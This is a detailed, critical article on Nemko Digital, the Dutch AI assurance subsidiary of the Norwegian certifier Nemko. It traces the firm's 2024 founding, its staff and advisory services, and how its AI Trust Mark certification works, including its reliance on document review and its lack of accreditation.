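# Nemko Digital: how a Norwegian product-safety certifier entered AI assurance

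## From electrical safety to a digital company: the founding and its reasons

Nemko Digital, based in Amsterdam, sells advice, assessment and certification for artificial intelligence (AI), data and digital products. It has existed as a company since June 2024 and belongs to Nemko Group, a Norwegian business that has tested and certified electrical equipment since 1933. Much of its work is AI assurance, which means assessing an AI system, or the way an organisation manages its AI, and giving others evidence of the result. Most public information about the company comes from Nemko's own notices, brochures and staff articles, supplemented by a little register data.

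### From national approval to a worldwide business

Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll, which became known as Nemko, began in 1933 as a foundation for the mandatory safety testing and national approval of electrical equipment in Norway. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had similar bodies, Demko, Fimko and Semko. By Nemko's account, the mandatory role ended in 1990. Norway was then preparing to join the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to a few non-members, and it replaced its approval scheme with the European Community's product-safety directives. Nemko "had to change to survive and grow", the company writes. It became a self-owned foundation, a legal form without shareholders, with a supervisory council drawn from industry, trade organisations, consumer associations and utilities. The foundation became the sole owner of the operating company.

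Nemko is a mid-sized business that says it now serves 7,000 customers in 80 countries. The other three Nordic bodies have become part of larger groups (UL, SGS and Intertek), so Nemko is the only one still independent. The foundation's annual accounts, held by the Norwegian business registers (Brønnøysundregistrene, *Årsregnskapet for regnskapsåret 2023*, 2025), show group income of NOK 1,207.5 million in 2023, up about 26 per cent on the year before. Operating profit more than tripled to NOK 53 million, and equity was NOK 597 million. The group therefore entered 2024 with money to spend on a new venture.

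The foundation's registered purpose still centres on electrical equipment. According to *Stiftelsen Norges Elektriske Materiellkontroll Nemko*, a profile on a company-data site, the foundation must maintain a competitive test laboratory and certification body through its wholly owned company, Nemko Group AS. It may also take on tasks that stimulate innovation and the forward-looking use of technology, and work in adjacent fields through companies it owns. An AI subsidiary fits that wording, but the profile dates from December 2025 and the clause may be newer than the subsidiary. The profile also gives the foundation's starting date as February 1995, whereas Nemko gives 1990. The 1995 date is probably that of a register entry.

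### How testing, certification and accreditation fit together

Before a manufacturer sells an electric kettle, somebody has to check it against stated safety requirements. Checking a product, process or organisation in this way is called conformity assessment. A laboratory tests the kettle against a published standard, checking, for instance, whether current leaks into the metal casing and whether the kettle overheats when it boils dry. A certifier then reviews the test report, often inspects the factory, and issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the certifier's mark on the product. The testing, inspection and certification (TIC) industry does this work for a fee, which the manufacturer normally pays.

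Because manufacturers pay for certification, buyers need some reason to trust the certifier. One is accreditation, in which an authorised body examines a laboratory or certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a defined list of tasks. In Norway a state agency, Norsk akkreditering, does this, and its *Årsrapport 2024* describes it as the national body for technical accreditation. A notified body has a further, legal status. A country has designated it to carry out the outside checks that EU law requires before some products go on sale, and only notified bodies may do these checks. Many medical devices need one, but the manufacturer of an ordinary kettle may declare that the product meets the law and apply the CE marking itself.

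Until around 1990, Norwegian law required manufacturers of products such as kettles to have Nemko's certificate to sell them in Norway. After that requirement ended, Nemko had to persuade customers that its mark was worth paying for.

Certifiers also assess organisations. Nemko Scandinavia's *Certificate* (2025), first issued in 2019, confirms that the Norwegian firm K-Sim's management of information security meets the standard ISO/IEC 27001. It does not cover the security of any particular program. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the equivalent international standard for AI. It covers the policies, responsibilities and risk controls an organisation uses to manage its AI.

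The duties under the EU AI Act depend on how risky a system's use is. The Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on high-risk uses, requires transparency for some others (a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine) and places almost no requirements on most of the rest. For many high-risk uses, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself; for others, the provider needs a notified body. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the first prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to an AI brochure from BSI, the British standards body and certifier.

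### The founding, 2020 to 2024

Nemko moved into digital work four years before it set up Nemko Digital, by buying System Sikkerhet, a data-security consultancy in Arendal founded in 1986. In Compliance's *Nemko Acquisition of System Sikkerhet Deepens Cybersecurity Platform* (2020) dates the announcement to 13 March 2020. System Sikkerhet advised on critical digital infrastructure and evaluated IT products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation. It still does these evaluations, and Norsk akkreditering's *Accreditation scope for TEST 182* lists it as an accredited laboratory for them. In Nemko's press release, chief executive Per Ove Øyberg attributed the purchase to emerging cybersecurity regulation and to customers who would need certified products.

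Nemko later applied the same reasoning to AI, but the two firms have little organisational connection. Neither the notice announcing Nemko Digital nor its early brochure mentions System Sikkerhet, which remains a separate Norwegian company with about a dozen employees. The earlier venture did not pay off quickly either. *Nemko System Sikkerhet AS*, a profile on the same company-data site, shows income of NOK 9.1 million in 2022, 6.0 million in 2023 and 6.6 million in 2024, with a loss of about NOK 2.6 million in both 2023 and 2024. Øyberg was right that regulation was coming, but the firm's income in 2024 was barely above its 2021 level. Other parts of the group may have picked up cybersecurity work that these figures leave out.

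Shahram Maralani, who would later run Nemko Digital, joined Nemko as chief digital officer in August 2022, according to Nemko's *Posts by Dr. Shahram G Maralani*. He had been a manager at the larger Norwegian certifier DNV for nearly 20 years. Nemko (2022) announced his appointment on 1 November and said he would carry out a digital roadmap and set the group's digital strategy. Øyberg hoped that the resulting tools would make Nemko more efficient, give customers and employees a better experience and "create additional revenue streams for the company". The notice did not mention AI, and the only technical component Øyberg singled out was a data warehouse. Nemko's wish for new digital revenue is therefore on record before any plan to earn it from AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks after the notice.

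That plan became visible in December 2023. On 9 December, EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI Act. On 18 December, Nemko published a post by Maralani, *Building Digital Trust* (2023), which defined digital trust as users' confidence in digital systems and suggested certifications and audits as tangible proof that a company follows the rules. Maralani's second post, *Navigating the Global AI Regulatory Landscape* (2023), followed on 22 December. It explained the AI Act and the new ISO/IEC 42001, spoke of a "regulatory wave", and advised businesses to work out which rules apply, build competence, assess risks, and design policies that meet the standards.

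Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Governance, Risk and Compliance Services*, an early undated brochure, repeats the four steps of that advice in almost the same words and offers a service for each: "regulatory discovery" to find the applicable rules, training courses, risk analysis and custom policy design. The match suggests that the business idea was largely in place six months before the company was founded.

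Nemko Digital was founded on 21 June 2024, according to Liza's *Information about Nemko Digital*, a commercial page of Dutch company data. On 1 August, the day the AI Act came into force, Nemko told its newsletter readers in *AI assurance services for Digital Trust* (2024) that it had recently incorporated a service for the "safety assurance of digital technology" in the Netherlands. The notice does not name the Act. It lists the new company's activities as learning material, webinars, events and workshops, but does not include certification. Nemko did not explain there why it chose the Netherlands, but Maralani already lived and worked in the country, and a Dutch company is based in the EU, while Norway is not a member.

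### What the register data show

Liza lists the new company's main activity as advice on management and business operations. It reports equity of minus €436,402 for 2024, lists no employees and gives no turnover figure. An official extract from KVK, the Dutch business register, would add the directors' names but would not show how the business is doing.

The activity label suits a company that began with advice and training, but such labels are broad, so it is little guide to what else the company may do. Brønnøysundregistrene's *Nemko System Sikkerhet AS* lists that firm under computer consultancy, although it runs an accredited laboratory. The zero for employees is even weaker evidence, because Liza explains that it can mean either no staff or no information. Enterprise League's *Nemko Digital*, a directory profile and not a strong source either, puts the number at 10 to 20. Nemko's August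 2024 notice named two contacts for the new service, though another group company may have formally employed them.

Negative equity means that the company owed more than it owned. This is fairly ordinary for a six-month-old subsidiary, though it would look alarming in an independent firm. Salaries and rent fall due before customers pay, and if the parent covers the gap with loans instead of share capital, the subsidiary's equity becomes negative. The shortfall was roughly NOK 5 million, less than 1 per cent of the group's equity a year earlier and about a tenth of the group's operating profit for 2023.

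Nemko's treatment of System Sikkerhet is a rough guide to how it may treat Nemko Digital. In 2023 System Sikkerhet's paid-in capital rose by NOK 2.55 million, almost exactly the loss it made that year, so its owner evidently put in money to cover the loss. By the end of 2024 a further loss had turned its equity negative, but it was still operating. Nemko appears willing to keep small digital subsidiaries running at a loss. If it does the same in Amsterdam, Nemko Digital's survival is not evidence that it makes a profit. The 2024 balance sheet does not show how much the company has sold since, or whether the group has put in more money.

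One possible reason for a separate company is impartiality. Accreditation rules prevent a certifier from certifying a management system that it helped to design. According to the registered purpose quoted in Webagent's *Nemko Scandinavia AS*, the group's Norwegian laboratory and certifier may take part in other activities through companies it owns only if these do not compromise its integrity or conflict with its accreditation. A group that wants to sell both AI advice and AI certificates has good reason to keep the two somewhat separate. Nemko did not mention this reason in 2024, so it remains an inference.

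### The reasons Nemko gave, then and later

In the August 2024 notice, Nemko gave two main reasons: a worldwide wave of legislation was affecting nearly all digital services, and lawmakers and society had grown critical of companies that introduce new technology quickly and carelessly. Nemko concluded that "move fast and break things" would stop being a workable business strategy and that companies wanting AI's benefits would need help with governance. It cited no survey, incident or customer numbers in support. In its early brochure, Nemko added that it had supported trust in physical products for ninety years and was extending the same service to digital ones. It said demand for assurance of digital products was growing but gave no figures.

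In a later, undated interview with Interface, a business magazine, Maralani recalled that when the regulations began to take shape, "we saw that there was going to be a tsunami of change". His posts from December 2023 support this recollection, since he was writing about a regulatory wave half a year before the company existed. He also told Interface that he wanted the company to be among the top five players in the field, an ambition the 2024 notice does not mention. The interview is less reliable on older history. Interface writes that Nemko saw European harmonisation in the early 1990s as a chance to expand, whereas Nemko's own history describes it as a matter of survival.

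A second retrospective reason comes from inside the company. *The AI Trust Mark* (Fernández Peñalver, 2026) says that Nemko Digital recognised a clear need for a certification framework as AI governance became a global priority. This explains why Nemko created the AI Trust Mark, its own voluntary certification for AI, but it is poor evidence about the founding, because neither the notice nor the early brochure mentions such a framework.

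The law arrived more slowly than Maralani expected. In December 2023 he wrote of a two-year grace period from the final text, which, counted from the Act's entry into force, would have ended in August 2026. Instead, the EU amended the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus on AI and delayed parts of it, chiefly the duties on high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case records. Providers of those systems had the most pressing legal reason to buy assurance, and they now have more time. Nemko Digital's staff have had to adapt to the delay. The line under a September 2026 article listed in the company's *Insights* reads, "The AI Act was delayed. Transparency was not".

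Nemko's sales argument has shifted along with the timetable. Maralani wrote in 2023 that any data-driven system deployed in the EU would have to comply with the Act, which was an overstatement because the Act requires little of low-risk uses. Fernández Peñalver concedes that providers of low-risk AI may not face the same obligations, but argues that they should seek certification anyway because procurement teams and business customers increasingly ask for proof of responsible practice. She also argues that the simpler rules in the Omnibus do not reduce the expectation of good governance. Both writers work for Nemko, which sells the service, and neither gives figures for demand. But Nemko has relied on the case for voluntary certification since 1990, when it began selling its mark to manufacturers that were no longer legally required to have it.

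The new EU legislation also went beyond the AI Act. Two of the nine articles that Nemko Digital listed between June and October 2026 deal with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. That law is much closer to the group's older work on household and industrial equipment. A company that had relied entirely on the AI Act's original dates would have been in a worse position.

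Larger certifiers saw the market the same way. Remi Eriksen, the chief executive of DNV, named the safe use of AI in industrial applications among the areas where his company had significantly increased its impact in 2024. That makes Nemko's judgement look reasonable, but it also makes a place in the top five harder to reach, since DNV has more than 15,000 employees and Nemko Group had about 550 when it bought System Sikkerhet.

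## The people and the services

### The people

Maralani wants to compete with the leading certifiers, and he learned certification at one of them, DNV. At different times he was its global director of technology and quality and its regional director of business assurance in Central Europe, according to The Org's *Dr. Shahram Maralani*, an undated profile on a site that publishes company organisation charts. Nemko writes that he has an engineering degree, an MBA and a doctorate in management. He brought long experience of how a certifier works, but nothing in this background is specific to AI.

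He is now managing director and a board member of Nemko Digital, and also the group's chief technology officer, responsible for its certification and market-access services. He therefore oversees both the group's certificates and a company that sells advice. Two other members of the group's management also came from DNV. Nemko's *Trusted Leaders in Testing and Certification* lists DNV GL, as DNV was then called, as the previous employer of Øyberg, the chief executive, and Kristian Myrbakk, who heads legal affairs and risk.

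Pepijn van der Laan, the global technical director, was previously director of AI and data at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, according to Nemko Digital's *Blog Post by Dr. Pepijn van der Laan*. His past work ranges from procurement chatbots to company-wide oversight of AI models, and he has led a team of 90 data scientists. He probably arrived more than a year after the founding, because the oldest article on that page dates from October 2025 and the company's 2025 brochure quotes four staff members but not him.

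Bas Overtoom, the global business development director, was a consultant too. His background is in business and IT transformation and AI governance, according to Nemko Digital's *Blog Post by Bas Overtoom*. He spent seven years in Asia and advises AI start-ups for a Dutch venture capital fund. Nemko Digital's *Speaker Spotlight* (2025) calls him a "key architect" of the AI Trust Mark, so the person in charge of finding customers for the mark also helped design it.

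Mónica Fernández Peñalver is an AI ethics specialist. She studied neuroscience at Edinburgh and AI at Radboud University, and worked on detecting and reducing bias in AI systems before joining Nemko, according to its *Resource Center*. She was there from the start, when the August 2024 notice listed her and Eva Hureau as its two contacts. By June 2025 she was head of AI assurance and led the development of the company's assessment methods.

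Gustavo Sánchez, also on the staff, has worked on AI security, including adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to fool a model) and critical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *Gustavo Sánchez*. Angelo Saji, the global sales lead, has a background in business sales and the Dutch start-up scene and co-founded a gaming company, according to Nemko Digital's *Angelo Saji*.

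Of these six people, one came from research on AI ethics, two from consulting, and one each from certification, security and sales. The two from consulting had worked on AI governance before, so it is fair to call the team AI governance specialists, but most of the six did not come from AI ethics. This count is rough because Nemko or Nemko Digital wrote most of the profiles, and they cover people who write articles and speak at webinars. The consultants who do most of the client work may have other backgrounds.

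Nemko Digital is small. The only usable headcount is Enterprise League's estimate of 10 to 20 employees, which was online in March 2026. In 2026 the company recruited mostly for sales and advice. In February it was looking for a sales lead and a Dutch-speaking standards consultant, and in July for someone to help build a consulting practice in AI governance technology. For another post, *AI Trust Expert Consultant (5–8 Years)*, it asks for strong experience of standards and regulation. None of these four posts is for a tester or an auditor, although testing and auditing are the parent group's main trades.

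Nemko Digital gets some of its expertise from outside its own staff. Its webinars on ISO/IEC 42001 feature Gurunandan Savnal of PeopleSys Consulting, a chartered accountant, fraud examiner and qualified lead auditor with more than three decades in consulting. For product certification, it can turn to Stuart Beck, who runs Nemko Group Certification from Ottawa.

### What a client receives

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and wants to know what the EU AI Act requires. Nemko Digital would first help it list its AI systems, with the models and datasets in each, and work out whether the company counts as the provider or the user of each system. The next step is to classify the systems by risk. In *AI Trust*, a 2025 brochure with the same title as the early one, Nemko Digital offers to sort systems into high, medium and low risk. The Act has no medium category, so a useful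 report would have to name the Act's own category and give the reason. This software is high risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

A gap analysis then compares what the client does now with what the law requires. It covers, for example, whether the client has checked its training data for bias and whether a recruiter can overrule the ranking. The client receives a report on the gaps, with recommendations, and can buy a step-by-step plan for closing them. It may also get help writing a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how it behaves. Nemko Digital claims on a September 2026 service page, *Digital Product Compliance & Global Market Access*, that most products reach "compliance readiness" within 8 to 16 weeks. It does not define readiness or give the number of products behind the claim.

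A governance maturity assessment looks at the whole organisation. *AI literacy* (Overtoom, 2025) lists the model's eight parts: leadership and governance, management of the AI lifecycle, external stakeholders, people and culture, operations, risk management, compliance, and technology. The assessors use surveys, interviews and the client's own policies, at a high level or in detail, and the client receives a report and an evaluation statement. Van der Laan has written that most organisations are at stage 1 or 2, so the result is presumably a numbered stage. The assessment covers how an organisation manages its AI but does not test the AI itself, so an organisation could score well and still run a poor AI system.

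Preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 takes longer. The standard has 38 controls, ranging from an AI policy to records of where data came from. Nemko Digital's *Introduction to AI and Data ISO Standards* (2026), a set of webinar slides, divides the work into five steps: training, a gap analysis, improving particular processes, building the full management system, and support through certification. A client can buy one step or all of them. The gap analysis takes four to seven weeks, with one or two spent understanding the client's situation, two or three finding the gaps, and one or two drawing up a plan of action.

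Another certifier normally issues the certificate at the end of this process. According to the slides, Nemko Digital's part consists of internal audits, paperwork and contact with "certification bodies and auditors". A 2026 service page also describes support up to an external audit, although its heading, "ISO 42001 Implementation & Certification", could suggest that Nemko Digital issues the certificate itself.

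Nemko Digital polled the audience at a 2025 webinar, and Overtoom reported that about 80 per cent were only exploring the standard, while the rest had at least started to implement it. People who attend an introductory webinar are likely to be beginners, so the poll is weak evidence of demand in the wider market. Savnal told the same audience that they did not have to implement the whole standard or seek certification, and later mentioned Nemko's trust marks as another option.

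Staff training was among the first things Nemko Digital sold. Overtoom's slides from March 2025 divide a client's employees into leaders, product owners, developers and ordinary users, and assign courses to each group. A programme might open with a one-day workshop for top management. Suggested measures of success include completion rates, how much people remember and how often they apply the training at work. Overtoom presented the legal duty to train as falling on users of high-risk AI and the public sector. This understated the law at the time. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act had required all providers and deployers of AI to take steps to make their staff sufficiently AI-literate.

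The last of the advisory services is helping clients choose and set up AI governance software. A large company may run hundreds of models, and it needs more than a spreadsheet to track who approved each one and whether it still works properly. Nemko Digital partners with some of the software vendors. Its 2025 brochure lists two partners, IBM, for its watsonx product, and FairNow, whose platform keeps an inventory of a client's AI and checks it for bias.

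FairNow announced its partnership with Nemko Digital on 11 March 2025. Sung (2025), in *Partnership Announcement*, called Nemko Digital a "global AI trust advisory firm". In line with that description, Nemko Digital supplied advice and assurance, while FairNow supplied the platform. The arrangement was not exclusive, as FairNow announced a partnership with another firm, Zertia, in the same release. On 4 November, Nemko Digital (2025) announced a second new partnership, with Deeploy, whose software monitors models in use and helps to explain their outputs. The two firms would build Nemko Digital's governance framework into Deeploy's platform, according to the announcement, which includes no joint customers or commercial terms.

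In March 2026 Nemko Digital still listed FairNow as a key partner. By August, Nemko Digital's *AI Governance at Scale* named only IBM and Deeploy, followed by the placeholder "[add remaining partners]". The list was evidently unfinished, so FairNow's absence does not show that the partnership has ended.

These partnerships give Nemko Digital practical knowledge of the products, but they also make it a less neutral adviser. Its webinar on selecting governance software examined two platforms in depth, IBM's and Deeploy's. A client who hires the company to choose a platform should ask whether it earns anything if a partner's product is chosen.

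Nemko Digital also sells certification through the AI Trust Mark, which clients can show to their own customers. Most of its other services produce reports, plans and training for internal use.

### From AI governance to digital products

The offer changed considerably in two years, as the company's own lists of services show.

| Date | Main services listed |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Learning material, webinars, events and workshops |
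| Early brochure, about 2024 | AI governance; AI regulatory compliance; training |
| 2025 brochure | AI regulatory compliance; AI governance; AI management systems; AI in products and services; governance software; training; advice to governments |
| March 2025 slides | Compliance roadmap; AI management systems; governance assessment; AI Trust Mark; software; AI literacy |
| June 2026 | Digital product regulatory compliance; AI governance and organisational readiness; AI skills and software; assurance and trust marks |
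| August 2026 | Cyber and data foundations; digital product compliance and market access; AI governance and ISO/IEC 42001; AI Trust Mark testing and assurance |

Nemko Digital's early brochure listed eight governance services and eight compliance services, nearly all concerned with policies, roles, risks and documents. Part of the growth in 2025 was repackaging, since gap analysis and risk classification now appeared twice, once for organisations in general and once for makers of products. Other services were new, including advice to governments on designing their own AI rules and a line of services for products, aimed at electronics, medical devices, robotics, cars and machinery. The parent group already served several of these industries.

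The training catalogue moved in the same direction. The early brochure had a separate block on AI ethics, built around case studies. The 2025 version combined ethics with the use of generative AI in offices in a block called "AI at Work", and added a block on AI in products and software. Certification was not among the seven areas in the 2025 brochure, but the AI Trust Mark was one of six offers in Overtoom's slides of 31 March 2025. Nemko Digital was therefore presenting the mark, and possibly selling it, within about nine months of the founding.

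Until then almost everything Nemko Digital offered had concerned AI. The 2025 brochure cites the Cyber Resilience Act only as a source for its AI risk management service. It lists no service for the two main EU laws on data: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, and the Data Act, which governs access to the data that connected products generate. *Industry Leaders Unite to Accelerate Trustworthy AI Adoption at Scale*, which Nemko Digital published on 17 June 2026, names all three laws. Its title for the first of the company's four areas, "Digital Product Regulatory Compliance", does not mention AI.

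The change makes sense for a certifier of household appliances. If a phone-controlled kettle contains no AI, the AI Act does not apply to it, but its maker still has to secure the software under the Cyber Resilience Act and give the owner access to usage data under the Data Act. If the app stores the owner's name and habits, GDPR applies too. Nemko's existing customers make many such products.

It is unclear exactly when the company decided to widen its scope. A report on a webinar in February 2025 already describes Nemko Digital as a provider of AI, cybersecurity and data services, so the company had the ambition well before it had a detailed offer. In June 2026 its home page, *Providing Trust in a Digital World*, still described only AI services. By August the company had a separate page for cybersecurity and data services, *Cyber & Data Foundations*, with offers ranging from secure software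 development to data platform design. Training, a main service from the beginning, was no longer one of the four headings.

This is a lot for a company of perhaps 20 people. Sánchez's profile covers AI security, which is only part of the services on the new page. Some of the group's experience with the Cyber Resilience Act is in Texas, where Bryan Heenan manages cybersecurity for Nemko USA and evaluates products under related EU rules. Nemko Digital can presumably call on colleagues like him, but it is unclear how often it does.

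It is also unclear how much of the wider offer customers have bought. Nemko Digital's brochures and service pages give no sales figures, client numbers or independent assessment of the quality of its work. The 7,000 customers in its slides are the whole Nemko group's. The pages for cybersecurity and data, digital product compliance, and AI governance each have a "Proven Results" section, and all three use the same example, an AI Trust Mark for a Samsung system.

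## How Nemko applies product certification to AI

### The argument from product safety

Few people who buy a kettle can test whether it is safe, and its maker has an interest in saying it is. A safety mark helps even buyers who do not understand the tests, because an outside body has checked the kettle against criteria that apply to every maker and would damage its reputation by passing dangerous products. The case for certifying AI is, if anything, stronger. A company that buys software to rank job applicants cannot see how the developer built it, and unfair rankings are much harder to notice than electric shocks from a kettle. The company could also use an independent check against known criteria and a visible sign that the product has passed.

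Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* (2025), the slides for an April 2025 webinar, presents "Digital Trust" as an extension of "Physical Trust". Fernández Peñalver wrote in 2026 that trust comes from independent verification, transparent assessment and recognised standards, not from claims alone.

In Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark Webinar Transcript*, Stuart Beck, who runs the group's certification bodies, said that governments and business customers often want more evidence of care than the law requires, as they already do on environmental matters. He also hoped that countries without AI rules might accept the mark, or even draw on it when writing their own.

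### How the AI Trust Mark works

Beck presented the mark as a new scheme in April 2025, but in the Korean press, Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' 'Remote Diagnosis for Home Appliances' Service Becomes First in Korea* and Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics AI appliances win first AI Trust Mark in South Korea* both say Nemko has run it since 2024. Their sentences are nearly identical, so both outlets probably took the date from the same press release. Nemko's own statements fit 2025 better. On 1 August 2025, Nemko's *Strategic agreement to commercialize the AI Trust Mark* described the mark as "now in full operation". Work on the criteria may have begun in 2024.

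Nemko Digital first establishes whether the client is a provider, which develops an AI system, or a deployer, which uses one, because the scheme covers both. It then sets the risk level: R1 for low risk, R2 for limited risk and R3 for high risk. The levels follow the AI Act's categories, but the company keeps its own criteria so that the scheme can adapt to rules elsewhere. A client can stop here and receive a signed statement of the risk level and a short report. Many had done so by April 2025.

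Products with several AI features are harder to classify. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice*, a report on a November 2025 webinar, gives the example of a surveillance camera with several kinds of video analysis. Assessors have to look at each feature, and some criteria apply only to high-risk ones such as biometric identification. A client may seek certification above the assessed level but not below it, according to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, a case study of Samsung's certificate, the first awarded.

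The main review covers nine criteria. Nemko Digital drew them from the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary US guidance on finding and handling AI risks.

| Criterion | What the assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Risk management system | A documented process for finding and reducing risks |
| Data and data governance | Sound handling of training, validation and test data |
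| Technical documentation | Detailed records of the system's design and function |
| Record-keeping | Logs of the system's operation and decisions |
| Transparency and information for deployers | Instructions that let deployers use and monitor the system properly |
| Human oversight | Ways for people to supervise the system and step in |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The client's own test procedures and results, matched to the risks |
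| Quality management system | Procedures that maintain quality throughout the system's life, chiefly for high-risk systems |
| Post-market monitoring | A plan for tracking performance and misuse after release |

These headings follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in order and almost word for word, so the Act has clearly shaped the scheme more than the other two sources. The R3 requirements cover all of the Act's duties on high-risk systems, according to the Samsung case study. The R1 and R2 requirements go beyond the Act in several areas. The workload rises with the risk. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark*, the scheme's web page as it stood in January 2026, estimates four to eight weeks for a low-risk system, eight to ten for a medium-risk one and ten to twelve for a high-risk one.

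An independent reviewer then validates the result (Fernández, 2025, *Nemko's Trust Mark bridges the gap*). The client receives the mark and a final report. Nemko also lists the product in a public directory, as it does for electrical certificates, so that buyers can check whether a mark is genuine and current. The assessors make a quick spot check after one year and reassess the product after two. The reassessment takes less work than the first assessment and can include any criteria Nemko has added since.

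The mark comes with a short code, such as "R1 dm mm", the example in the slides. Suppose a kettle maker receives this code for an AI feature that learns when the owner usually wants hot water. R1 means the feature is low risk and the maker has met the minimum for a low-risk product. The letters "dm" (data management) and "mm" (model monitoring) mean the maker has also chosen to meet stricter requirements for handling data about the owner's habits and for watching for predictions that get worse over time.

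Three more codes exist, for risk management, transparency and quality management. The kettle may lack them only because its maker never asked for the extra assessment. Beck said that clients with lower-risk products can pick and choose under the scheme. The code doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are. The number after the R stands for the risk of the product's use, but shoppers could easily misread R3 as a better grade than R1. An R3 product has, however, met more requirements.

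### How Nemko divides the work

Beck described the scheme as combining Nemko Digital's technical judgement about AI and the rules on it with Nemko Group's certification routines: criteria given to the client before work begins, the same method for every product, confidentiality agreements and an appeals procedure. Fernández and Beck (2025) add in their June 2025 slides, *AI Trust Mark*, that Nemko Group "remains as the conformity assessment body", which would make it formally responsible for the certificate. According to the Samsung case study, however, Nemko Digital issued the certificate, and its Korean partner conducted the interviews and document reviews.

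It matters who is responsible, because Nemko Digital also advises clients. The June slides describe "compliance as-a service", an eight-month programme in which Nemko's experts meet the client, comment on its work and guide it from risk classification to the mark. According to the case study, Nemko Digital also supported Samsung throughout the certification. Two months before the slides, Beck told his audience that Nemko's value lay in being independent and not embedded in its customers' processes.

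The two roles are compatible if different people advise and decide, and the reviewer who validates each result may provide that separation. But the slides do not identify the reviewer's employer, and a buyer has no easy way to check. The detailed criteria are also hard for outsiders to examine. Applicants receive them at the start, but the public descriptions give only headings and short summaries. By contrast, anyone can buy the safety standard for kettles and see exactly what the laboratory had to measure.

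### What the assessors do not test

To certify a kettle, a laboratory tests the kettle itself against limits set in a standard, and a second laboratory can repeat the tests. Assessors for the AI Trust Mark have instead worked mainly from documents and interviews. The April 2025 slides exclude direct testing of the AI model "initially", without giving a reason. The excluded tests include those for bias, performance and explainability (how well people can understand the reasons for an output).

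A webinar attendee asked whether the evaluation would detect bias that the developer had missed. Fernández Peñalver replied that Nemko would check whether the developer had suitable processes for finding and reducing bias, but would not test for it. If the maker of the recruitment software tested its rankings for bias against women but not against older applicants, a good assessor should spot the gap in the test plan. But if the maker ran the right tests badly, the assessor might well miss the problem.

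The mark therefore applies to a product, as a safety mark does, but is based largely on the kind of evidence auditors collect when they certify a management system. This evidence is valuable because no test of a finished model would show where all its training data came from or who will act on complaints. But a certifier of electrical goods tests the product as well as inspecting the factory, whereas Nemko's 2025 scheme relied on the process review and the client's own test results.

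Interface wrote in its profile of Maralani that the mark shows only that the company has done the necessary due diligence, and does not guarantee that a product is completely safe. Nemko Digital has been less careful. On its January 2026 web page, it promised to verify that a client's systems "meet the highest standards of safety", but stated further down that the mark did not include tests of bias, accuracy or explainability, or full attempts to break into the product. A buyer who knows Nemko from electrical goods could reasonably expect those tests.

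Nemko Digital's position on testing had partly changed by late 2026. In January the company was still "exploring internal testing processes". In September its service page *AI Trust Mark, Testing & Independent Assurance* offered tests of bias, explainability and robustness, including resistance to deliberate attacks. The page also described the mark as certifying a system "based on independent testing".

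Nemko Digital therefore now sells testing, but it is unclear whether a product must pass these tests to earn the mark. The page lists the tests and the mark as separate services. Three months earlier, Fernández Peñalver had still described the mark as assurance about governance processes, risk controls, transparency and accountability. The scheme depends on independence, but on the page the question "Who performs the independent assurance?" is followed only by the placeholder "[answer]".

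### Accreditation

Beck told the April 2025 audience that the service "isn't accredited at this time". He said this was because standards were still developing and regulators were still working out how to appoint notified bodies for the AI Act. Nemko would seek accreditation once the authorities set out a clear route. Until then, a client that had to prove compliance with a particular AI law would need a further check by an accredited body after obtaining the mark.

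Nemko's electrical business has outside supervision. For example, OSHA's *Certificate of Recognition* shows that the US workplace-safety agency recognises Nemko North America as a testing laboratory only for work within an approved scope. In 2025 no comparable authority checked whether Nemko was competent to award the AI Trust Mark, or whether it kept its advisory work separate from its certification work.

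The lack of accreditation also limits what the mark can do for its most likely customers. It can prepare a company for a legal assessment but cannot replace one. Yet in a poll at a June 2025 webinar, 93 per cent of respondents gave alignment with rules such as the AI Act as their main reason for seeking the mark, according to Nemko Digital's *Webinar Report*. The other 7 per cent chose market position and customer trust. The number of votes is unknown, and people who attend such a webinar are already interested in compliance.

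Beck's explanation was reasonable at the time. In September 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* similarly concluded that too few suitable standards existed for accreditation to improve quality much in the near term.

The explanation has since weakened, because other certifiers have gained accreditation. By November 2025 the British accreditation service, UKAS, had accredited BSI to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). In March 2026 the German certifier DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation authorised to assess sensitive biometric systems under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. BSI secured accreditation for similar work that month.

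However, neither kind of accreditation would cover a voluntary mark for AI products in general, and the rules for such marks remain unsettled. An international guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems was still a draft in autumn 2026, open for comment until 3 November (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026).

The standards for the AI Act are further along. On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition of EN 18286, a standard for the quality management that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. In a webinar two days earlier, BSI (2026) had explained that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully meet those requirements, partly because an organisation can choose which of its controls to apply. BSI sells both standards, but the difference is real. Nemko Digital's R3 criteria draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and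 will probably need to take account of the new standard. Fernández had already promised to update them as standards for the Act appeared.

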